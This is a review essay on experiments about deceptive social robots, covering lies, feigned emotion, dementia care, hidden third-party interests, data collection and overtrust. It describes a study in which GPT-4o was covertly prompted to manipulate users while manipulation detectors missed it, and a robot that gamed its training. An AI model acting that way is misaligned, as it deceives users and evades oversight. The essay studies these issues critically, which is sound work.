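*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* later compared cheating with rudeness. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, in the control group, just stretched its hand. They reacted emotionally to all three kinds of bad behaviour, but only cheating made them talk to the robot more.

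People can also think that robots are conspiring against them when the robots look nothing like humans. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people bet chocolate coins on finding a particular card among three on a tablet. Two robots shaped like desk lamps sat with them. The researchers introduced one as the dealer, which played against the participant, and the other as an adviser, which recommended a card by pressing a button. Neither robot could speak, and a researcher operated both from outside the room.

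For half the participants, the adviser was right in all ten rounds. For the others, it was right in the first nine rounds and wrong in the last. The bet in that round was double or nothing, and these participants lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned to each other and made the same cheerful movement.

In interviews afterwards, 18 of the 24 people who had received the bad advice discussed the robots' intentions. Sixteen said the adviser had worked with the dealer to deceive them, and two thought it had made a mistake. "They were celebrating together, that I lost," said one. Nobody in the other group brought up the robots' intentions. Those who had lost also had more negative attitudes to robots in general on all three parts of a questionnaire. The researchers had balanced the groups using attitudes measured a few days earlier, so the difference probably arose during the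 session.

The comparison between the two groups is weak because one had just lost all its winnings while the other had kept winning, so disappointment alone might explain some of the change in attitudes. The researchers had also staged the joint celebration, which strongly suggested a plot. A third group that received the same bad advice but saw no celebration would have helped separate the effect of the celebration from that of losing.

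Two of the supporting results are also weaker than reported. People who received the bad advice rated the adviser as less warm and placed the two robots closer together on a diagram of their relationships. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for each difference, but the test statistics, 1.8 and 1.9 with 46 degrees of freedom, correspond to p-values of about 0.08 and 0.06 in an ordinary two-sided test.

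**Deception for fun.** Turkish ice cream sellers are known for holding out a cone on a long rod and whisking it away as the customer reaches for it. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does the same with an imitation cone on a 55-centimetre rod. A sensor tracks the person's hand, and the robot dodges it with five tricks, such as flicking the cone to the other side or swinging it away in a wide arc. Magnets attach the rod and cone so they come off safely if anyone bumps into them.

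The researchers recruited 91 people and analysed the answers of 90. Each participant received the cone once directly and once after the tricks, in random order. They had not been told to expect deception. Afterwards they rated each handover on seven-point scales.

The tricks increased people's pleasure and engagement but made them trust the robot less and feel less safe. Kim and colleagues measured these effects with partial eta squared, for which 0.14 counts as large. It was 0.45 for pleasure, and 0.50 for both the robot's reliability and perceived safety. People found the robot slightly more competent (0.06) but felt much less competent themselves (0.62). Their ratings of the robot's ethics, transparency and benevolence all fell.

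The length of the tricks made no significant difference to these ratings, and people who managed to take the cone did not feel safer than those who did not. Kim and colleagues conclude that the deception itself made people feel less safe. But the deceptive handover also involved a rod moving quickly near their hands, which the direct one did not, so the motion may partly explain the fall in perceived safety. Testing a robot that made the same movements without withholding anything would help to settle this.

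In the study, people could enjoy a trick and still trust the robot less for it, so a maker that judged its robot only by customers' enjoyment would miss the loss of trust. Customers were willing to pay about the same for the ice cream with or without tricks, except in the group with the longest tricks, who would pay an average of $9.87 with them and $4.59 without.

### Lies, blame and apologies

Several experiments reviewed by Esposito and colleagues concern false statements by robots. In an experiment by Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi (2023), 37 people played a memory card game, and a robot gave some of them incorrect suggestions. These players considered the robot less reliable and had less faith in its abilities. The more incorrect suggestions they received, the less willing they were to accept later ones. These effects may not be specific to deception, since players would also stop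 following a robot that made honest mistakes.

A lie about blame is harder to mistake for incompetence. Luc Wijnen and colleagues (2017) had a robot deny its mistake and blame the person working with it. They measured trust with a game in which people decide how many tokens to give a partner. The 14 participants, aged 18 to 30, gave the robot significantly fewer tokens after it blamed them. They also rated it as less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible, but no less intelligent or human-like. They had evidently changed their minds about how the robot would treat them, but not about how capable it was.

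In *Lying about lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard tested whether a robot can repair trust after someone catches it in a lie. People drove in a simulator with a robotic assistant that lied to them about the presence of police. Esposito and colleagues report that 45% of the 20 people who took part in person followed the robot's advice about their speed, explaining that they had assumed it knew more about the situation than they did. Of the 341 people who took part online, 31% followed it. The robot's physical presence might explain the gap, but the groups also differed in age, averaging 19 in person and 36 online.

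After the drive, the participants discovered the lie. The robot then responded in one of five ways: it offered no apology, apologised without admitting the deception, apologised for the deception, explained why it had lied, or made an emotional apology. Trust fell in every case, though in the online version the size of the fall depended on the wording. The in-person version had only 20 participants, so the researchers were unlikely to detect a difference between the responses.

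The robot had no remorse to express, and Esposito and colleagues class its emotional apology as deception about its inner state. If the apology works, it uses a second deception to repair the damage from the first. The largest study in their review, by Andres Rosero (2023), involved the same kind of deception. Its 1,565 participants blamed a robot less if it justified its actions by what it wanted, although it did not want anything. Esposito and colleagues could not identify which statistical tests lay behind this result, so it deserves more caution than the sample size suggests.

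How well an apology works may depend on what people think went wrong. *I don't believe you* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) reports findings from psychology that trust recovers differently after a failure of competence than after a failure of integrity, and that recovery also depends on whether the offender apologises or denies the offence. A robot that gives wrong directions because its map is old has failed in competence. If it invents a police patrol, the failure looks like one of integrity, and better maps would not restore trust.

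### Feigned feelings

Experiments on displayed emotion rarely establish that anyone formed a false belief. Anouk van Maris and colleagues asked whether an emotional robot would deceive older adults. Esposito and colleagues summarise two papers from this work, each with 14 participants, possibly the same people. Some participants met a Pepper robot that expressed emotion through its voice, head, arms and posture, and others met one that did not.

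People found the emotional robot more socially present and gave higher ratings when asked directly whether they had feelings for it. But they were no more attached to it on a longer questionnaire. Most people's attachment stayed low, although a few were strongly attached throughout. The emotional robot did not measurably increase distress.

These results are reassuring about the short-term effects on most participants, but they do not show whether the display deceived anyone. A person can become attached to a robot without believing it has feelings, or believe it has feelings without becoming attached to it. To test for deception, the researchers needed to measure what participants believed about the robot's emotions. With only 14 participants, they could also easily have missed a moderate effect on attachment.

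Katie Winkle and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a robot that encouraged them to exercise was deceptive. One version of the robot expressed pleasure and excitement about meeting the participant, a second claimed to share the participant's preferences about exercise, and a third made no social conversation. In the first part of the study, most of the 92 participants considered the robot either not deceptive or deceptive but acceptable. Those who saw no deception often explained that the robot was only a machine. People were more certain that the robot was deceiving them when it claimed to share their preferences than when it claimed to be excited. In the second part, 121 people compared the versions, and the vast majority considered none of them deceptive.

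The talkative robots nevertheless persuaded people to do more repetitions of the exercises than the silent one. So a false display can coincide with a change in behaviour even if the person does not regard it as deception. Winkle's comparison can't show that the falsehood was necessary, because the talkative robots were also more sociable, and a robot that chatted truthfully might have been just as motivating.

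Robots that feign emotion may sometimes help the people they deceive. Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin (2016) tested 34 people with an average age of 69 on a task that required them to move and think at the same time. In one condition, the robot made a happy, surprised gesture whether or not their answers were right. Participants performed no better than with accurate feedback, but they found the task less demanding. When asked whether robots should deceive people for their own good, they gave ambiguous answers, though they were slightly more willing to accept deception in settings such as medicine or rescue work.

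A feigned emotion can also be hard to interpret. Byeong June Moon and colleagues (2021) had a robot tell 48 people "I am okay" or "I am not okay" in a cheerful or sad voice, which did not always match its words, and measured how much people donated to it. A sad voice reduced donations, but sad words increased them by arousing empathy. Donations fell slightly when the voice made people suspect a malfunction.

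### Robots in dementia care

People with dementia may find it harder than others to keep in mind that a robot is a machine. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies in which 558 participants met 21 robots. Most of the robots resembled animals, such as the seal Paro and several cats and dogs. The evidence is mainly researchers' and carers' reports of what participants said and did, because the studies were not experiments on deception.

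Participants often took a robot's movement or sound as a sign of life. One woman, who had never seen a robot cat walk, asked whether it was injured. A woman with severe dementia repeatedly touched a crying baby robot's crotch, apparently to check its nappy. Some people took a robot cat's meowing for a request and became upset when they could not meet it. Another person screamed and went looking for a robot dog after staff took it away to clean it and change the battery.

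These beliefs were not fixed. One participant in a study of the robot cat JustoCat saw it as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others, depending partly on its purring and breathing. In other studies, people seemed to hold both views at once. One person felt sorry for a robot cat because it had "two broken legs", but added that it was a good job it wasn't real. A single question about whether the robot is alive would miss much of this. Caring for a robot is also not enough to show that someone believes it is alive, since this person felt sorry for the cat while knowing it wasn't real.

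Staff and researchers also contributed to false beliefs about the robots. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff or researchers introduced the robot. In four of these, they said clearly that it was a robot, but in one they treated it as a human baby. Staff introduced a robot called Sanne as a floor cleaner on seven occasions and as a cat on six. Thirteen studies described what staff said during the sessions, and in five, staff encouraged the impression that the robot was alive, for instance by telling a man that Paro liked him. In a study of Telenoid, a teleoperated robot, the people speaking through it often used a voice changer to sound more like a child.

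A resident who takes Paro for a living seal may therefore have got the idea from its fur, its cooing or what staff said about it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the studies do not provide enough evidence to establish which robot features deceive people. To find out, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for example by switching off the simulated breathing, and have staff introduce the robot in the same words each time.

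None of the 26 studies reported telling participants the truth afterwards, though some researchers may have done so. Such debriefing is the usual safeguard in deception experiments, but it works poorly for people with dementia, who may need it most. Correcting a false belief can distress them, and they may soon forget the correction.

### Whether people notice

Deception would be less dangerous if people could reliably tell when a robot was misleading them. In a study by Marynel Vázquez and colleagues (2011), summarised by Esposito and colleagues, a robot refereed a multiplayer game of whack-a-mole. In its honest mode, it announced the real winner of each round. In its deceptive mode, it considered all the players who had responded within a short time (half a second in one version) and named as winner the one who had lost most often so far.

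The 24 students had trouble telling the modes apart. They became more suspicious when the referee switched from honest to deceptive, but not less suspicious when it switched from deceptive to honest. The more suspicious players also tended to think the robot was malfunctioning. After learning that the referee had lied, the students were no less willing to play again. Perhaps they didn't mind because the lies had made the game more even and little depended on who won.

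People look for signs of deception in a robot's face as well. Birgit Endrass and colleagues (2014) showed smiles on a robot to 96 people, who rated lopsided smiles as less happy than symmetrical ones. Whether the smile involved the eyes made no significant difference. A designer who wanted a false smile on this robot to look genuine would therefore do well to focus on the mouth.

Human liars sometimes give themselves away through involuntary signs, such as a higher-pitched voice. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving robots similar signs, so that a robot telling a kind lie would hint that it was lying. The researchers have designed an experiment in which a student plays the code-breaking game Mastermind while Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, gives feedback. In two of the three conditions, Furhat praises the student's guesses even when they are bad.

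In one condition, the robot lies calmly. In another, it widens its eyes as if afraid, blinks 50% more often, raises its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on certain words, stumbles, and pauses for a third to half a second. The researchers expect these signs to make the robot seem more human and its behaviour more transparent. They also predict students will trust this robot more than the calm liar but less than one that gives honest feedback. The paper presents no results.

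This may not protect anyone, because people are not very good at reading such signs in each other. The proposal cites research in which only raised pitch and wider pupils were particularly reliable signs of lying, and even their effects have shrunk over time. Someone who noticed Furhat hesitate might also attribute it to a slow connection.

A robot shows signs of nervousness only if someone has programmed it to, whereas a human liar's voice may rise however hard she tries to control it. A company that wanted to deceive its customers would leave the signs out, and customers who had learned to expect them might then trust its robot more. The display would also be false, since the robot does not feel nervous. If a robot's makers want people to know that its praise is unreliable, they could have it say so.

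### What the experiments leave out

Most of these encounters lasted one session. Dragan's online participants adapted to an exaggerated path within six rounds, so first results can quickly become outdated. Owners who live with a robot for a year have more chances to notice that it is misleading them, but they may also stop watching it. Some of the dementia studies lasted months, but none experimentally tested how a false belief develops. Many of the other participants were university students, who may be more familiar with technology than the average buyer of a home robot. The studies also do not report ethnicity consistently enough to compare cultures.

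The stakes were also low, for good ethical reasons. People lost chocolate coins or a round of a game, and even the drivers in Rogers's study were in no physical danger. Participants knew they were taking part in research and may have assumed the university would not let a robot harm them. This could have made them more trusting than they would be at home, or more alert to tricks, but the experiments do not show which.

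Researchers have mostly tested robots that give false signals, and Esposito and colleagues found far less work on robots that conceal or omit something. None of the robots described here hid a running camera, the kind of case that most worries critics of home robots. The robots usually misled people about a bottle, a card, a police patrol or the robot's feelings. Researchers have mainly used written scenarios to study whether people can tell that a robot is serving somebody else's interests.

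Finally, Esposito and colleagues looked only for deliberately programmed deception, so their review includes no cases like the laundry robot that learned in training to lay one neat towel on top of a crumpled heap.

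## Robots that serve someone other than the user

In the central form of masked intent, a robot appears to help the user but works for someone else, such as its manufacturer or a landlord. It may still do its visible job well. For example, a companion robot that listens patiently to a widower's stories can be good company while also sending his remarks about money to a firm that sells annuities.

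Danaher would ask his Cyrano question here, which is whose motives the robot's signals really serve. The answer may be harmless, as when a physiotherapist scripts a robot's encouragement so that a patient keeps exercising. The less welcome possibilities Danaher raises include companies gathering marketing information, governments looking for terrorists, and robots with aims of their own. In the play, Roxane learns who wrote her letters only when it is too late, and she could not have found out by reading them more closely. To answer the question, the widower would need to know where the recordings go and who pays for them, which he likewise can't learn by listening to the robot.

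### The argument from betrayal

Danaher argues that when a robot conceals a capacity and uses it against its user, this is often a betrayal. He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. A buyer and a seller have a thin relation, in which a contract sets the terms and few duties outlast the exchange. Families and friends have thick relations. They share a history and a sense of belonging, which Margalit calls "glue". The argument then runs as follows:

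1. People in a thick relation owe each other loyalty, so neither should secretly work against the other's interests.
2. To betray someone is to dissolve the glue by giving her good reason to reassess what the relation meant. Typically, the betrayer keeps up signals of closeness while dealing with a third party, as in an affair.
3. Some relations between people and robots are thick.
4. A robot that acts friendly while using a concealed capacity against its user gives her good reason to reassess the relation.
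5. Such a robot therefore betrays her, and pointing to some other good that the deception serves will not easily excuse it.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Danaher gives two reasons to accept it. Companies design and sell some robots as friends or carers, and he thinks these companies still have the duties of those roles even though the product is a machine. He also thinks a robot can create the glue of a thick relation by sharing moments with someone, laughing with her and helping her. He accepts that other robots, such as a self-driving car or a robot barista, may never have more than thin relations with people.

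Margalit suggests that only humans can have thick relations. Danaher answers with ethical behaviourism, his view that consistent and complete behaviour entitles people to treat a robot's displays as genuine. He acknowledges the irony that hidden deception can be a betrayal only if the robot's friendliness was not itself deceptive. Anyone who sides with Turkle must conclude that there was no relation to betray.

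Ethical behaviourism also poses a problem for the third premise. Danaher says that a robot may be a "false friend" if it shows affection at some times and acts against its user's interests at others. A companion that passes on its user's confidences does exactly this, so his own test suggests that the relation was never thick. He could reply that an unfaithful husband's marriage was still real enough to betray. That reply works well for a husband who loved his wife and lied to her, but less well for a robot whose maker had planned from the start to sell the recordings.

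The argument is easier to defend if the company is the betrayer. A company that sells a "companion" invites trust, and it can abuse that trust through the robot whether or not robots are capable of friendship. The law already imposes special duties of loyalty on lawyers and trustees, and Danaher considers the related idea of imposing them on robots or their makers. He thinks this could work well in some cases, but his reservations are that these duties now cover only a narrow range of professional relations and that relying on them alone would overlook the benefits of closer relations with robots. Someone who doubts those benefits has little reason to share the second reservation.

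One objection to Danaher's view is that people might not expect loyalty from robots, since in studies of moral dilemmas they expected robots to follow a more utilitarian code than humans. Danaher replies that these studies used trolley-style dilemmas, in which an agent decides whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and did not involve close companions. In any case, people could be entitled to loyalty from a robot even if they don't expect it.

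Danaher rejects any claim by a manufacturer that the robot owes its loyalty to the company, because the robot shares its life with the user and the company is outside that relationship. He compares a robot that lives with several people to a person whose duties to different friends may sometimes conflict. Loyalty to one person can also mean deceiving another. Danaher expects owners to sometimes want their robots to mislead outsiders for them, as a father might cover for a son who has vandalised something. An outsider who took such a robot for a neutral helper would face masked intent, even though the robot was loyal to its owner.

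### How people judge a robot that secretly records

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people online to judge one of three short stories, each based on one of Danaher's types of deception. In the first, a housekeeping robot in a rented holiday home secretly recorded the guests. In the second, a robot in a home goods shop said it was in pain while helping an employee move something heavy, so she had a colleague take its place. In the third, a care robot told an elderly widow that her husband was still alive.

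| Story | Mean approval (−100 to +100) | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Saw no deceiver besides the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 19.9% |
| Feigned pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75.3% |
| Comforting lie | +22.7 | 62.4 | 78.6% |

Participants thought the feigned pain and the comforting lie were about equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie. The choice of story accounted for 35% of the variation in approval and 6% of the variation in perceived deceptiveness. Perceived deceptiveness therefore cannot fully explain why people objected so much more to some robots than to others.

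The purpose of the deception seems to have mattered more. Asked how they would justify what the robot did, 98 participants defended the lie to Maria as preventing harm or sparing her feelings. Only 38 offered one of the common defences of the recording, usually that it protected the property against robbery. Another 58 said nothing could justify the recording, compared with 10 for the lie.

In the recording story, 111 of the 161 participants named the property's owner or manager as a deceiver, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people saw this robot as a "vessel" for someone else's deception. Asking participants to explain whether anyone else had been deceptive encouraged such answers. But all three groups answered the same question, so its wording does not explain the difference between the groups.

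Differences between the stories might explain why readers condemned the recording but not the lie to Maria. The lie was meant to comfort her, whereas the recording served an owner who stood to gain from it. If Maria's nephew had told the robot to lie so that she would not change her will, readers would probably have condemned the lie too, and blamed him. Because the study used only one story for each type of deception, its results cannot separate the effect of the type from the effect of whose interests the robot served. It is also unclear how closely everyone read the stories, since only 60% of the recording group explicitly named the recording when asked which behaviour they had been judging.

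Rosero and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the recording as a betrayal in Danaher's sense. They did not measure this, and holiday guests have little or no relationship with a cleaning robot. If anything, the ratings suggest that people strongly condemn a concealed interest even when there is no friendship to betray.

People were less likely to name a human as the deceiver in the other two stories. Even among those who mentioned that the robot was programmed, 62% in the pain story and 43% in the lie story named no human. Rosero and colleagues cite a related experiment by Gratch and Fast with software agents rather than robots. Students who received harsh feedback blamed an agent less if they believed someone had programmed it in advance than if they believed a person in another room was responding through it.

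### Being told of an interest and having to notice it

Readers of the holiday-home story were told about the recording, but guests in a real holiday home would have to find out for themselves. *The robotic mentalist* (Finkel and Krämer, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment closer to that situation, with 200 participants, most of them students at a German university.

Each participant asked a Pepper robot to recommend a gift voucher for someone they knew. The robot asked five questions, such as how athletic the person was, then recommended a dinner in the dark, a saltwater bath and a city trip regardless of the answers. A hidden experimenter triggered its lines from the next room. Half of the participants had read that a student research project supported the robot, and the other half that a profit-making voucher company did. In both groups, the robot's tablet showed the organisation's logo.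 In the company group, all three vouchers came from the sponsor, although the robot had promised to consider other companies' vouchers.

The company's involvement did not significantly change how competent, trustworthy or caring participants thought the robot was, how well they thought the vouchers suited the recipient, or how likely they were to buy one. Afterwards, participants could give up points in a charity quiz in exchange for the robot's hints, and 66 people in the company group did so, compared with 65 in the other group. Participants who considered themselves good at seeing through sales tactics reacted no differently. When asked who had decided which vouchers to show them, 84% of all participants said the robot.

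Most participants noticed the organisation, but it did not change what they thought of the robot. At the end, 146 of the 200 correctly remembered whether the organisation was a company or a student project. The company group also rated the organisation's intent as slightly more manipulative, at 4.82 out of 7 against 4.32, although an error limited that comparison to 91 people.

To discount the robot's advice, participants had to think about how the company made its money, notice that every voucher came from that company, and compare this with the robot's promise to consider other sellers. They had to do this while talking to a kind of robot that more than 90% of them had never dealt with before. Rosero's readers, by contrast, learned the hidden fact in a few lines, and the researchers then asked them directly whether the robot was deceptive.

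Goal inference helps explain the difference. A helpful robot might have chosen the same three gifts, so the recommendations gave participants little reason to consider that this robot might be trying to sell the company's vouchers.

The two studies differ in too many other ways to test this explanation cleanly. Secretly recording people in a holiday home is much worse than giving biased advice about presents. Finkel and Krämer's participants may also have judged sensibly, since the vouchers were just as suitable whoever sponsored the robot. The researchers planned their sample to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed small ones. They also note that a company would be more conspicuous in its own shop than in a university laboratory. A better test would give everyone the same robot with the same concealed interest, explain that interest to half of them and leave the rest with only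 the clues.

### Robots that belong to someone else

A visitor may know even less than an owner about whose interests a robot serves. In *Perceptions of Agent Loyalty with Ancillary Users*, Reig, Carter and colleagues (2021) define "ancillary users" as people who interact with an artificial agent they neither own nor control. They had 48 people play spies searching the office of an absent man called A.D. for seven tags that encoded his password. The office also contained seven decoys, and removing too many would set off an alarm.

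An assistant in the office offered hints. Depending on the participant, it was a small tabletop robot with a tablet for a head, a tablet with eyes, or a voice from a pair of speakers. The researchers deliberately left its role vague, though all but six participants later said it belonged to the man who worked there. For half of the participants, five of its seven hints led to real tags and two to decoys, and for the other half these numbers were reversed.

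People who received mostly bad hints agreed more than the other group that the assistant had betrayed them (4.71 out of 7 against 3.29) and that it was loyal to someone else (4.50 against 3.17). These averages are close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that people were willing to consider disloyalty more than they firmly believed in it. Many people also kept cooperating. Those given mostly bad hints responded positively to about five hints on average, compared with about six in the other group.

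Participants often misjudged the assistant's goal. Eight of those it had mostly misled still described its goal as helping them. Another eight thought it wanted to hinder them, although most of its hints had been good. Every assistant gave both good and misleading hints, so a participant who remembered one striking hint could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

People who thought the assistant was loyal to someone else were less inclined to think it had made mistakes (a correlation of −0.42). This fits the idea that they treated error and disloyalty as competing explanations for bad advice. They were more inclined to think the assistant had made mistakes when it was a voice from speakers than when it was a robot (5.31 against 3.44), perhaps because nothing about the speakers suggested that it could see the room. A robot that turns its head towards each hiding place seems to know what is there.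 The assistant's form had no significant effect on ratings of loyalty or betrayal.

Reig and colleagues present the study as exploratory, with only eight people for each combination of form and hints. The words "loyal" and "betrayed" also came from the questionnaire, which followed right after a game about spying. One participant rejected the idea, saying that machines "do as they are programmed to do". A spy also has little reason to expect the owner's assistant to be on her side, so a dinner guest who discovered that her host's robot had been reporting her remarks might feel more strongly about it.

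### Suspicion of generous robots

People sometimes suspect a hidden interest when nobody has mentioned one. In *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), either a man or a Nao robot offered passers-by at a New Zealand university a cookie, and explained that it was left over from a meal with friends. Some people were also offered $2 to eat it. Fewer people accepted the cookie when it came with money, although conventional economics would predict that more would.

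| Who made the offer | Accepted the cookie alone | Accepted the cookie with $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |
| Man, imagined online | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, imagined online | 53% | 40% |

Lebrun and colleagues call the drawbacks that people imagine, such as a poisoned cookie, "phantom costs". They argue that people expect others to act in their own interest, and imagine a hidden reason when someone is unusually generous without a good enough one. In the online version, adding the money raised agreement that the robot had hidden reasons from 2.84 to 3.97 out of 7. For the man, it rose from 3.32 to 5.08. In person, 28 of the 60 people offered money by the robot mentioned such suspicions when explaining their decision, compared with 7 of the 56 offered only a cookie.

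The study does not show whether people who distrusted the cookie suspected the robot or whoever had put it on the table. The in-person figures also cover only people who stopped. After noticing the greeting, 388 people walked past the robot and 17 walked past the man, and some of the most suspicious people may have been among them. Those who suspected a hidden reason were technically right, because both the man and the robot were there as part of an experiment.

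These people became suspicious because the offer was strange. Pepper's vouchers were an ordinary recommendation, and participants barely reacted to the company behind them. Someone who relies on this kind of suspicion may therefore refuse a harmless cookie and accept biased advice. If Lebrun and colleagues are right, a company can also calm suspicion by giving a reason that sounds sufficient. For example, a manufacturer that sells a home robot at an unusually low price might say it wants to get robots into more homes. That could be true and still leave out what the company earns from the robot's recordings.

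### Hidden incentives in chatbot conversations

A robot that talks can also serve a third party by changing what its user believes. The most direct evidence comes from a chatbot without a body, so it applies to robots only by analogy. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked the language model GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the researchers had secretly instructed the model to pursue a harmful aim, such as making the user more dependent on it or steering her towards a purchase. In others, they gave it a hidden aim that would benefit the user, or no hidden aim.

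Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For instance, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful hidden aim. Across all conversations, ratings moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction.

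The researchers also told the model to use tactics such as flattery and guilt, so the hidden aim alone may not have caused the shift. However, they cite an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), in which a model with a covert incentive was nearly as effective without explicit psychological strategies as with them. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, so their results do not show whether the change lasted.

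They also tested whether existing automated tools for detecting manipulative or deceptive language could identify the conversations that changed people's minds. Most of the tools' scores had almost no correlation with how much beliefs changed. The strongest correlation was only 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness. A company that scanned its robot's conversations for manipulative phrases could therefore miss the conversations that influenced users most.

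A manufacturer or deployer could put the same kinds of incentive into the prompt of a social robot that uses a language model for speech. The robot's face and daily presence might make its advice more persuasive, or might give its owner more chances to notice a pattern in that advice. Shen and colleagues' experiment cannot show which of these effects would occur.

### Operators and data collection outside the laboratory

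Some companies have demonstrated humanoids in public while people partly controlled them. At an event in California in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that humans had remotely controlled some of what the robots did. At least one robot told a guest who asked that a human was assisting it, so Tesla did not hide the operators from everyone. But people who watched short clips online could not tell which words and gestures came from software, so they could easily have overestimated what the robots could do alone. That would have benefited Tesla, which was trying to impress investors.

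1X has been more open about its operators. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in 2025, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. Stern knew this and told her readers.

Data collection can be harder to notice than an operator. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the security researchers Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre found that the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, sent sensor and software-status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the person operating it. This establishes that the data left the robot, but not how anyone used it. Manufacturers often collect such data to find faults, and an owner might have agreed if asked. Outsiders can also take over a robot and use it for purposes that neither its owner nor its maker intended.

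Consent does not always solve the problem. Rosero and colleagues describe a case that MIT Technology Review reported in 2022, in which Roomba J7 robot vacuums photographed people at home while iRobot was testing new software. The images included young children and someone on the toilet. Contract workers labelled the images as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. iRobot said the people had agreed to have images collected, but they presumably did not expect strangers to see such private ones, and nothing about a vacuum cleaning the bathroom floor would have led them to expect it.

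## Misplaced trust and the harm it does

Someone who trusts a robot is judging both how well it works and what happens to the data it collects, and can be right about only one of these. The people whose test Roombas photographed them at home may have judged the robots' cleaning quite accurately, but they were wrong about where the pictures would go.

### Trust in competence and trust in motives

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) quotes Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. A robot can fail to help because it is bad at its task or because it is pursuing a different goal. Users who trust a robot's competence expect it to be able to do its task, while those who trust its motives expect that its objective and the people behind it will not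 work against them.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is and whose interests it serves. Overtrust is more trust than the robot merits on either count, and undertrust is less.

Suppose a home robot reminds its owner to take her medicines. She checks its first 100 reminders against the packets and finds 98 correct, which gives her good grounds to trust its competence. If the robot also recommends a sponsor's vitamins, her checks are no evidence about whether that advice is good. A more capable robot would be more dangerous here because it would be better at persuading her.

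Undertrust also does harm. In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) describe three remote-controlled combat robots sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers refused to take them on patrol because the robots had moved unexpectedly in earlier tests. Engineers had since strengthened the design, so if that fixed the problem, the soldiers were giving up useful machines.

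A wrong belief about a robot's goal causes harm when somebody acts on it. The examples below are invented, but each shows a plausible way this could happen.

| What the user believes | What the robot is doing | What the user does | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is reaching for the glass on her left | It is reaching past her for a pan | Stays where she is | The arm hits her |
| It is following her doctor's schedule | It is repeating a time that a relative entered wrongly | Takes a second dose | Poisoning |
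| It is keeping her company | It is also recording for someone else | Talks about her savings | Fraud |
| It is making a delivery | It is carrying a stranger's camera | Holds the door open | A break-in |
| It is beeping for attention | It has detected smoke | Switches it off | A fire |

In the last case, undertrust causes the harm. Most experiments have studied situations involving advice, secrets or doors, because researchers can't reasonably let a robot arm hit a participant.

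### Following a robot out of a building

In the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a conference room. Half of the 26 people in the main experiment saw it navigate badly. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes it leading volunteers into the wrong room and circling twice before it found the right one.

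Each volunteer then filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was glowing red and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had used to come in. All 26 volunteers followed the robot.

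In smaller follow-up trials, the researchers looked for failures that would stop people from following the robot. They told some volunteers that it had broken down, and for others they had it point to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people across all the trials followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who didn't follow its instructions must have been in the follow-up trials. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

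Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, since a building's emergency robot might well have information about where the fire is. Washburn and colleagues report that only a third of people noticed the doorway they had entered by, so many may not have considered leaving that way. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but few people faced it.

In virtual evacuations, the same group had found that people could lose much of their trust in a robot after one mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested ways to repair that trust with 319 participants in a simulated office. An apology or a promise to do better could restore trust if the robot gave it when it next asked for trust, but not right after the mistake. The researchers suggest that in the physical experiment, with smoke in the hallway and little time, the robot became an authority figure.

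Later results are mixed. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 112 people in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed. Alan Wagner worked on both this study and the earlier one, so the two results come from closely connected groups. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) could find only one outside test of a physical robot, by Boukas and colleagues, whose robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees.

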